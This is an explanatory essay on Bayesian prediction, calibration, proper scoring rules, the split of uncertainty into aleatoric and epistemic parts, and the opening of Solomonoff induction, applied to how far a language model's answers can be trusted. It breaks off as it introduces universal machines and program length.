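# Bayesian prediction and Solomonoff induction as ideals of uncertainty about a model's answers

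## What it means to be uncertain about a model's answer

Bayesian prediction and Solomonoff induction describe how an ideal reasoner would turn evidence into probabilities. In Bayesian prediction, the reasoner weighs each hypothesis in a set by how well it fits the evidence, then uses those weights to average the hypotheses' predictions. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff extended the set to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to shorter programs. Computers can carry out Bayesian prediction exactly only in small cases, and they can never carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Researchers still use both as standards for judging neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, whose wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones.

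A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Every answer therefore has some probability under the model, but that probability may not measure how far anyone should trust the answer.

### Three probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of an obscure nineteenth-century clergyman, and the model answers 1848. "The probability of 1848" could refer to at least three numbers.

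The *output probability* describes only the model's behaviour. It is the share of times the model would answer 1848 if the user asked it the same question repeatedly.

Another quantity is the *probability that the answer is correct*. For this one question it is 0 or 1, because 1848 either is the clergyman's birth year or isn't. It becomes a useful fraction only over a group of questions. For example, perhaps 30% of the birth years that the model gives for people this obscure are right. A different grouping, such as all clergymen or all answers in the 1840s, would give a different figure.

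The *ideal probability* of 1848 is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to it from the same evidence the model had, which is its training text and the wording of the question. If that text contains nothing about the man except his century and profession, the ideal probability is perhaps one or two percent. It doesn't change if the model keeps repeating the year, or if the year happens to be right.

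Researchers can find the output probability by asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers, or by reading it directly if they have access to the model's internals. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reads the probabilities of the tokens that spell "heads" and "tails", then rescales the two to sum to 1. If a model gives 0.42 to "heads", 0.18 to "tails" and the remaining 0.40 to unrelated words, the rescaled probability of heads is 0.70.

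That 0.70 need not agree with what the same model outputs about the coin in words. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, measured the gap in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it sets of 100 flips from an ordinary program and asked whether each set came from a coin with a stated bias. The model was good at rejecting the wrong biases. Then they asked it to produce flips itself. Across 101 target probabilities between 0 and 1, with 100 separate requests for each, the share of 1s differed from the target by about 25 percentage points on average. Stating the probability of both outcomes in the prompt halved this error. Similar problems appear with other models and distributions. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested eleven frontier models on fifteen distributions, and ten of the eleven failed on every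 distribution when each number came from a separate request.

A model can output "heads" nine times in ten without being 90% sure of heads, just as a person who always calls heads out of habit may know that the odds are even.

With facts, the output probability is more informative, but it still isn't the probability that the answer is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Such scatter is some evidence that the model lacks the fact. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, for instance when its training text repeats a popular error, and the output probability of that wrong answer is then close to 1.

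### Chance, missing knowledge and unfinished calculation

Take three questions that a person might put to a model:

- Will this fair coin land heads?
- What is the obscure clergyman's birth year?
- Is $2^{61} - 1$ a prime number?

A reasonable person could be unsure about all of them, for quite different reasons.

The coin is the standard case of *aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice. It is the uncertainty that would remain even if the right hypothesis were available, and here the right hypothesis is simply "heads with probability one half". The clergyman's birth year is a case of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more evidence could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, set the two side by side with a neat pair of examples: does a coin land heads or tails, and does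 the Swahili word *kichwa* mean "head" or "tail"? Someone with no Swahili would put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary settles only one of them. (It means "head".)

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can estimate how much knowledge a model is missing. No pattern connects one person's birthday with another's, so a model cannot work out a birthday that its training text lacks. The researchers use a method from Alan Turing, which estimates the share of facts missing from a sample from the share that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a model trained on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

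Uncertainty about whether $2^{61} - 1$, or 2,305,843,009,213,693,951, is prime is different. Anyone who understands the definition of a prime already has all the information needed to answer the question, and lacks only the result of a calculation. This is *logical* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what a reasoner already knows but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. Ivan Pervushin proved in 1883 that the number is prime. A person with no time to check might note that about one odd number in 21 of this size is prime, and put the probability near 5%. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would put it at 1 without any evidence, because standard probability theory assumes that the reasoner has already drawn every logical consequence. That assumption makes the ideal a poor guide for anyone with limited computing time, and theories of logical uncertainty are attempts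 to fix this.

Language models have the same difficulty with much simpler calculations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, so no further training text is needed. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

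Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how a person sets up the problem. Someone who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might predict the landing, and what had counted as chance would then count as missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this and treat the two kinds as relative to a fixed choice of inputs, outcomes and hypotheses. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that machine-learning researchers have used the two terms for many different quantities, including the spread in the data, the model's own predictive uncertainty and its accuracy, and have then drawn conclusions about one from measurements of another. Their criticism seems right, and it applies especially to language models, whose output probability is one more quantity the terms could refer to. The distinction is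 still useful when someone can act on it. An archive might settle the birth year and a few seconds of computing will settle the prime, but the only way to learn how the coin lands is to wait.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change the probabilities of hypotheses. Suppose a historian has narrowed the clergyman's birth year to 1848 or 1852. From what she has read so far, she assigns *prior* probabilities of 0.6 to 1848 and 0.4 to 1852.

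She then finds a worn gravestone and reads the last digit of the year as a 2. Each hypothesis gives a probability to that reading, which is the hypothesis's *likelihood*. If the true year is 1852, she would read a 2 with probability 0.9. If it is 1848, the worn 8 would pass for a 2 with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, which gives the *posterior* probability of a hypothesis $h$ after evidence $e$:

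$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(e \mid h')}$$

The product is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for 1848 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for 1852. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives probabilities of 0.14 for 1848 and 0.86 for 1852. If a burial register with the same error rate independently gives 1852 as well, repeating the calculation raises the probability of 1852 to 0.98.

A colleague who had started with a probability of 0.9 for 1848 would have ended at exactly 0.5 after seeing the gravestone. The two historians can disagree without either making an arithmetic mistake. Bayes' rule determines how to update a prior but not which prior to start with, so an ideal probability is always ideal relative to some prior.

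If everyone agrees that a coin is fair, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5 after a thousand tosses. But if its fairness is in doubt, the tosses are evidence about its bias, and the uncertainty about that bias is epistemic.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Anyone can compare a forecaster's stated confidence with the results, even though the forecaster cannot look up ideal probabilities. *Calibration* means that confidence matches results, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The statistician Philip Dawid described this requirement in 1982 using weather forecasts. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

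A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly. One forecaster gives every answer a 60% probability of being correct, which is the base rate, or the overall share of correct answers. Another gives 90% to 500 of the answers, of which 450 are right, and 30% to the other 500, of which 150 are right. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second gives a reader any idea which answers to trust.

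Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed that a standard calibration check can fail to distinguish a forecaster who uses current information from one who ignores it. In their simulation, an ideal forecaster sees the current state of the atmosphere, while a "climatological" one ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every day. Over 10,000 rounds, the usual diagnostic histogram was essentially flat for both, which forecasters take as a sign of good calibration. The paper recommends looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts, meaning those most concentrated on a few outcomes.

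### Two penalties that reward honesty

A scoring rule folds calibration and sharpness into one number by charging a penalty for each forecast once the outcome is in. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

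*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one who gave it 1/8 has a loss of three bits.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Brier wanted a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by misstating their beliefs. Such a rule is now called *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty only if she states exactly what she believes. Suppose she believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table gives the average penalty she should expect for stating various probabilities. The last column adds a rule that looks just as sensible, in which the penalty is the absolute difference between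 forecast and outcome.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

She gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting her honest 0.70 under the Brier score and log loss, but by claiming certainty under the plain gap. In the Brier column, misreporting a belief $p$ as $q$ adds exactly $(q - p)^2$ to the expected penalty, a result that appears in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009).

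The two calibrated forecasters from before also differ on both scores. The one who always says 60% has an average Brier score of 0.24 and a log loss of 0.97 bits, while the one who sorts the answers has 0.15 and 0.68 bits.

The Brier score and log loss differ in how they treat overconfidence. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is at most 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives probability zero to an event that then happens, her total log loss becomes infinite, and no later prediction can reduce it. The total log loss over a series of predictions is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes, provided that each prediction takes the earlier outcomes into account.

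Developers train language models to minimise log loss on the next token, which gives some reason to expect the models to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a model's probabilities for its likelier outputs were too high or too low overall, rescaling them by a single factor would reduce the loss, so training should already have removed the error. This argument supports only a weak form of calibration, in which the probabilities are right on average for outputs above a single probability threshold. The argument fits OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after this first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers.

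The tests that developers use to compare finished models mostly reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 90%.

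Scores compare forecasters over many questions, but neither a score nor the outcome determines the right probability for a single answer. Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that is 98% sure a certain driver works in upper management. Someone can check the driver's job, but can't check in the same way whether 98% was the right amount of confidence. An ideal is therefore useful even if nobody can compute it. Given a prior and the evidence, it defines the probability that the answer should have had, which is the quantity that practical methods estimate. Without such a definition, if two methods assign 60% and 85% to the same answer, we can see that they disagree, but it makes no sense to ask how far off either of them is.

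## The Bayesian predictive distribution

Before the historian opens the burial register, she can calculate how likely she is to read 1852 there. Her probabilities after seeing the gravestone are 0.14 for a birth in 1848 and 0.86 for one in 1852. If the true year is 1852, she will read 1852 in the register with probability 0.9. If it is 1848, she will misread it as 1852 with probability 0.1. She weights each case by its probability and gets 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 ≈ 0.79. If she had predicted from the more likely year alone, she would have got 0.9, which is too confident.

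Statisticians call this average the *Bayesian predictive distribution*. If the hypotheses are countable, meaning that someone could write them in a list (even an endless one), the probability of the next observation $y$ after evidence $e$ is

$$P(y \mid e) = \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,P(y \mid h, e)$$

Each hypothesis makes its own prediction, and its posterior probability determines how much that prediction counts. Some sets of hypotheses are too large to list, such as all the possible biases $\theta$ of a coin between 0 and 1. An integral then replaces the sum:

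$$P(y \mid e) = \int p(\theta \mid e)\,P(y \mid \theta, e)\,d\theta$$

The same formula also works for averages over many more hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction the hypotheses are computer programs, and in a Bayesian neural network they are the possible settings of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 32 times and gets 5 heads. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this case to check a trained network against the exact answer, which can be derived in a few lines.

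Start with a uniform prior, in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, a particular sequence of 5 heads and 27 tails has probability $\theta^5(1-\theta)^{27}$. The prior is flat, so the posterior is proportional to that expression. A distribution proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ has the name Beta($a$, $b$) and a mean of $a/(a+b)$, so the posterior here is Beta(6, 28). The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of $\theta$ over this posterior:

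$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{5 heads in 32}) = \int_0^1 \theta\, p(\theta \mid e)\, d\theta = \frac{6}{34} \approx 0.176$$

The best single fit, the bias that makes the observed tosses most probable, is 5/32, or 0.156. With $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the average is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace found in the eighteenth century.

The gap between 0.176 and 0.156 is small, but it grows when there is less evidence. After three tosses that all land tails, the best single fit is a coin that never lands heads. Forecasting with that fit gives an infinite log loss as soon as a toss lands heads. The Bayesian average gives heads a probability of 1/5.

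A different prior gives a different answer. Someone used to ordinary coins might start from Beta(50, 50), which puts about 95% of its weight on biases between 0.4 and 0.6. After the same 32 tosses, she would give heads a probability of 55/132, or 0.42. If the coin kept landing heads at the same rate, after 3,200 tosses she would give heads a probability of 0.167, and the person with the uniform prior would give it 0.156.

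### Two coins with the same odds

One coin is known to be fair, and another is a trick coin with two identical faces. Nobody has looked at the trick coin, and it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability that the next toss lands heads is 50% for both coins, so this probability alone isn't enough to tell which coin is on the table.

A forecast of two tosses can. Two tosses of the fair coin agree with probability 0.5, and two tosses of the trick coin always agree. The difference comes from how the predictive formula treats a pair of outcomes. If the tosses are independent once the bias is known, then

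$$P(y_1, y_2 \mid e) = \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,P(y_1 \mid h)\,P(y_2 \mid h)$$

Bayesian prediction multiplies the probabilities of successive tosses under each hypothesis, then averages the products across hypotheses. Multiplying two separate 50% forecasts gives the wrong answer for the trick coin, because its first toss reveals the second. The effect is weaker for the coin with 5 heads in 32 tosses. Its next two tosses are both heads with probability 6/34 × 7/35, or 0.035, whereas squaring 6/34 gives 0.031. The 7/35 is larger than 6/34 because a head on the first of these tosses would be evidence that the coin lands heads more often than it seemed to.

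Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow a similar contrast from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is unreliable. They also report a standard Bayesian reply that a person who has to decide now, on this one prediction, needs only the probability. That is true for an immediate decision, but people can often wait or look for more evidence, and then it matters whether there is anything left to learn.

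The joint probability also matters when someone relies on several answers at once, for example to judge whether a biography is free of errors. Suppose a language model answers ten questions about the obscure clergyman, and each answer has a 90% probability of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are right is about 35%. But if the main danger is that the model has confused the man with a namesake, there could be a 90% probability that all ten are right and a 10% probability that all ten are wrong. The confidence in each single answer is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the probability that all ten are right.

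Different beliefs can therefore produce the same forecast. Aswadi and colleagues point out that the forecast for a single coin toss depends only on the mean of the posterior. A person with the posterior Beta(6, 28) and a person who is certain that the bias is exactly 6/34 would make identical forecasts of the next toss, but only the first would update her belief about the bias after seeing it.

They give another example in which a prediction is the weighted sum of two inputs, and the two weights are unknown. One observation shows that the weights add up to roughly 1. Under a bell-shaped prior, the most plausible explanation is that each weight is about a half. Under a prior that makes some weights likely to be zero, there are two leading explanations, each with most of the weight on a different input. Both priors give each weight a posterior mean of 0.5, so both give an average prediction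 of 0 for a new case that depends on the difference between the weights. But values near 0 are the most likely under the bell-shaped prior, while the other prior gives a distribution with two peaks, one on each side of 0.

### Splitting the entropy

Information theory puts numbers on the difference between the fair coin and the trick coin. The *entropy* of a forecast is the log loss that the forecaster herself expects from it:

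$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

All the probabilities in this part are conditional on the evidence so far, $e$, which is left out to keep the formulas short. A 50% forecast of a yes-or-no event has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for such a forecast. The forecaster who believed that an answer had a 70% chance of being right expected a loss of 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of her belief.

For any outcome $y$ and any hypothesis $h$, simple algebra gives

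$$-\log_2 P(y) = -\log_2 P(y \mid h) + \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid h)}{P(y)}$$

The left side is the loss of someone who forecasts with the average. The next term is the loss of someone who knows that $h$ is right, and the last is the difference that this knowledge makes. Now draw a hypothesis from the posterior, draw an outcome from that hypothesis, and average every term over all such draws. The outcomes follow the predictive distribution, so the left side becomes its entropy:

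$$H(Y) = \underbrace{\sum_h P(h)\,H(Y \mid h)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_h P(h) \sum_y P(y \mid h)\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid h)}{P(y)}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The *mutual information* is the amount by which learning the right hypothesis would reduce the expected loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the hypotheses that still have weight make the same prediction. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces the use of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty to work by David MacKay in 1992 and by later researchers. Researchers usually treat the expected entropy as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The table compares the fair coin and the trick coin with a coin whose bias has a uniform prior.

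| Coin | Probability of heads | Probability that two tosses agree | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown bias | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Trick | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Evidence shrinks the mutual information between a coin's unknown bias and its next toss. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the total entropy of the next toss is 0.67 bits, of which only 0.02 bits is mutual information, so learning the exact bias would hardly improve a forecast of that toss.

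### Objections to the split

Nobody disputes the equation, which is a matter of algebra. The dispute is over whether its two terms deserve the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information is only an estimate of how much a forecaster's uncertainty would fall with more data, and often a bad one. Before the first toss of the coin with unknown bias, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Endless tossing would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0 if the coin has two heads, but would not reduce it at all if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits is an average over what the forecaster thinks might happen, and she knows almost nothing yet. The researchers found errors of this sort even in simulations simple enough to calculate every posterior exactly. The errors were largest when there was little data, and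 so most to learn, and they faded as the data grew from one observation to a thousand.

One proposal starts from the decision someone has to make and the loss that follows from a bad choice. A forecaster's uncertainty is then the loss she expects from her best available action. This is the entropy if she has to state a probability and is scored by log loss, and the variance if she has to name a single number and is scored by squared error. To say how much of that uncertainty is reducible, she must also specify how she will collect new data and learn from them.

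Mutual information is still useful in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing by mutual information gave better results than choosing by total entropy. Their explanation is that mutual information tracks how informative the next observation will be about the model's parameters more closely than it tracks the long-run fall in uncertainty.

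*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes a sharper objection by proving that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual measure, mutual information. The conflict appears in a case with two types of question. Every training example is of type A, and the answers to type A are coin flips. The answer to type B is a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that has no effect on the answers to type A. For a question of type B, the mutual information stays at 1 bit however many training examples arrive, though a single example of type B would remove it. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by this measure, but none of it is by the common definition, "the part that more training data would remove".

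A historian looking for the clergyman's birth year is in the same position if she keeps reading newspapers from a county where he never lived, when one page of the right parish register would settle it. Young accepts that "more evidence" should include evidence from anywhere, but notes that this changes the definition, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on what kind of data someone can collect. He distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different source would remove. In practice, the boundary is gradual. If a small fraction of the training examples are of type B, the uncertainty eventually falls, but halving that fraction roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

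Data can even create mutual information. In another of Young's examples, someone tosses two fair coins out of sight, and an observer wants to predict the second. Learning how the first landed would not help her. Then she hears that the two coins match. She still gives the second coin a 50% chance of heads, but learning the first would now tell her the second, so the mutual information between them has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

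Researchers also disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty the trick coin has. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* that the answer depends on the definition. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the hypotheses, the trick coin has as much as a coin can have. If it depends on how many hypotheses are still plausible, as in axioms that Wimmer and others proposed in 2023, the trick coin has almost none, because only two are left, and the coin with a uniform prior has the most. Other researchers measure it by the distance between a question and the training data, and the example doesn't contain enough information to calculate that.

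Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply to this in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They show that the derivation above works for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just log loss, and that many of the competing measures result from using different rules. With the Brier score, the total for all three coins in the table is 0.25. The epistemic part is 0 for the fair coin, 0.083 for the coin with unknown bias and 0.25 for the trick coin, the same order as with log loss. Under both rules, epistemic uncertainty is large when the hypotheses' predictions lie far from their average, and the trick coin's predictions of 0 and 1 are as far from 0.5 as possible.

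The rules do differ in other cases. If a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.45 to 0.85 is shifted down to cover 0.30 to 0.70, the Brier version of epistemic uncertainty stays the same but the log-loss version changes, because log loss treats a given step in probability as larger when it is near 0 or 1. Alamri and colleagues conclude that someone who dislikes this behaviour is objecting to the choice of log loss.

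Their reply deals well with the complaint that the measures contradict each other, but it doesn't address Young's proof or the finding that mutual information predicts the value of future data badly. The safest reading is that the split describes what a reasoner currently believes, in particular how much log loss she expects to save if someone tells her which hypothesis is right. Even then, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be difficult to separate in real systems. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods.

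### What averaging can cost

All of these calculations depend on a prior, but there is a guarantee that requires no assumption about how the world produces the data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof.

Let $x$ be the whole sequence of outcomes that actually occurs, and let $h$ be a hypothesis with prior weight $w$. The Bayesian average gives the sequence the probability

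$$P(x) = \sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(x \mid h') \;\ge\; w\,P(x \mid h)$$

The inequality holds because the sum contains the term $w\,P(x \mid h)$ and no other term is negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses it:

$$-\log_2 P(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(x \mid h) \;-\; \log_2 w$$

The total log loss on a series is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the whole series. The left side is therefore the total loss of the Bayesian average, and the first term on the right is the total loss of $h$. So the average loses at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more than $h$ over the entire series.

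If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024, for example as one of 1,024 equally weighted candidates, the average's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits. This limit doesn't grow with the number of predictions, so over a million predictions it comes to a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction. If one of the candidates predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty, its own loss is zero, so the average can lose at most 10 bits in total. The average loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times, however long the series goes on.

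The proof does not require any hypothesis to be true, and it holds for every possible sequence, including one chosen by an opponent to make the predictions bad. For this reason Sterkenburg also describes the average as a way of pooling the advice of many forecasters. After each outcome, the average gives more weight to the forecasters who gave that outcome a high probability, and its total loss stays close to that of whichever forecaster turns out best. If all the forecasters are poor, the average may be poor too.

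When the hypotheses form a continuum, each exact value usually has a prior weight of zero and the bound is empty. For the coin with a uniform prior, a direct calculation replaces it. The average gives any particular sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses the probability

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of sequences of that length with $k$ heads. It follows that the average loses at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits to the best bias that anyone could choose after seeing all the tosses. For 5 heads in 32 tosses, the average loses 22.7 bits and the bias of 5/32 loses 20.0. Over a million tosses, the difference can't exceed 20 bits.

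### Convergence to the truth

Bayesian consistency, as Sterkenburg states it for a countable set of hypotheses, is the theorem that if one of them generates the data, the average's predictions of the next outcome converge to that hypothesis's predictions with probability 1. The only condition on the prior is that it must give the true hypothesis positive weight. That weight can be as small as one in a billion, but no likelihood can raise a prior of zero. The historian who considered only 1848 and 1852 will therefore never arrive at 1850, whatever the next ten documents show.

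The theorem concerns predictions of the data that actually arrive. In Young's example, a forecaster who sees only type A questions will predict them as well as anyone can but remain at 50% on type B questions.

One way to meet the condition is to include as many hypotheses as possible. A computer can calculate only countably many probability rules, so a single average can give positive weight to all of them. Solomonoff induction is based on this idea. According to Sterkenburg, Bayesians more commonly hold that a prior expresses assumptions about the subject that nobody can justify absolutely. On that view, a consistency theorem shows what follows if the forecaster's assumptions are right.

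### A forecaster's faith in her own calibration

Dawid proved a related result in his 1982 paper on calibration. A coherent Bayesian, meaning someone who derives all her forecasts from one prior by updating, expects to be calibrated. She might group the days on which she gives a 30% chance of rain, or any other set of days that she could identify before seeing the weather. If the group keeps growing without end, she must give probability 1 to the share of rainy days approaching her average forecast for those days.

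The probability in Dawid's theorem is the forecaster's own, so the theorem does not guarantee that she will actually be well calibrated. Suppose she is convinced that a coin is fair and that the tosses are independent, and so is certain that about half of them will land heads. If the coin is bent and lands heads 90% of the time, she will forecast 50% forever and be badly miscalibrated, even though the theorem still applies to her. Dawid thought that the result counted against Bayesian theory. Real forecasters sometimes discover that their 30% forecasts come true half the time, and they adjust. A coherent Bayesian is certain in advance that she will not keep needing such corrections.

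Gordon Belot made a similar complaint about convergence theorems in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), arguing that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Take the hypothesis that a sequence of coin tosses will eventually settle into a repeating pattern. No finite run of tosses can prove or refute it. Suppose a Bayesian is open-minded about it, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some further run of tosses would bring her probability for the hypothesis above one half, and some other run would bring it below. Then there are sequences on which she keeps changing her mind forever and never reaches the truth. Belot showed that these sequences are typical in the sense topologists use, yet by the convergence theorem, she must give the set of all of them probability zero.

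A Bayesian can answer that "typical" in topology doesn't mean "probable". In endless tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet the topologically typical sequences are those in which it never settles. Few people would count this against the law of large numbers. Belot's theorem therefore doesn't show that failure is likely, but his weaker point seems right. The Bayesian's certainty that she will succeed comes from her prior and would be just as strong if the prior were terrible, so nobody else should count it as evidence that her forecasts are good. That evidence has to come from comparing her forecasts with outcomes.

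### When every hypothesis is wrong

In real problems, the true process is rarely among the hypotheses. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. Suppose a coin is fair, but a forecaster considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of one half. One head and one tail, in a given order, have a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the 30% hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the 80% hypothesis, so each such pair favours the 30% hypothesis by a factor of 1.31. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the posterior odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of the 30% hypothesis. The forecaster is almost sure that this false hypothesis is right, and gives the next toss a 30% chance of landing heads.

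She has converged on the candidate with the lowest log loss, and by that measure she can't do better without new hypotheses. Her forecast is still wrong by 20 percentage points, but she can't detect this error from the entropy split, because only one hypothesis has any weight left and the mutual information is therefore practically zero. She can detect it only from the outcomes, since heads keep turning up half the time.

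Researchers disagree about what to call such an error. Kirchhof and colleagues describe someone who fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data won't help as long as she uses only straight lines, so some researchers classify the remaining error as aleatoric. Others call it epistemic, because she could switch to curves. Alamri and colleagues treat it as a third term, the gap between the averaged forecast and reality. This term is often the one a user most needs to know, but nobody can calculate it from the model alone.

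With more hypotheses, the average may not even settle on the best one. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen gave an example from regression in 2017. They generated data in which roughly half the points were noisy and the other half lay exactly on the true curve, at a single spot. Their hypotheses included the true curve and many that were more complicated, but all of them wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. Although the points on the curve were very easy to predict, the posterior moved towards needlessly complicated curves that followed the noise, and for a while it got worse as the data increased. The resulting average predicted new points much less accurately than the true curve would have.

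This happens because an average of bad hypotheses can have a lower log loss than any of its members. The complicated curves agreed where the easy points lay and disagreed elsewhere, so averaging them produced a forecast that was narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere. This mimicked the uneven noise, which no single hypothesis could represent. The average therefore achieved a low log loss, in keeping with the bound of $-\log_2 w$. But it performed badly on squared error, which the bound doesn't cover and which matters more for finding where the curve runs. Grünwald and van Ommen slowed the updating by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, chosen from the data. In their experiments, this returned most of the weight to the simple curves.

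## Solomonoff induction

The forecaster who considered only coins that land heads 30% or 80% of the time could never learn that her coin was fair, because her list did not include fair coins. A Bayesian average needs a list of hypotheses and a starting weight for each, and Bayes' rule supplies neither. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed listing every computer program as a hypothesis and weighting each by its length alone.

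### Programs and their lengths

In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if it first reads a description of that machine. A computer that can run any program this way is a *universal machine*. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one.

A program for a universal machine is a string of bits. The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the machine, since different machines use different languages. But one universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so its shortest program for the task is longer than the other machine's by at most the length of the translator.

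Suppose an unknown process produces a hundred 1s in a row. A fair coin would produce this string with probability $2^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$, the same as for any other string of a hundred bits. Yet anyone who saw the hundred 1s would suspect a simple rule. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi note in *Algorithmic probability* (2007) that Laplace made this observation around 1800 but had no way to measure how simple a rule is.

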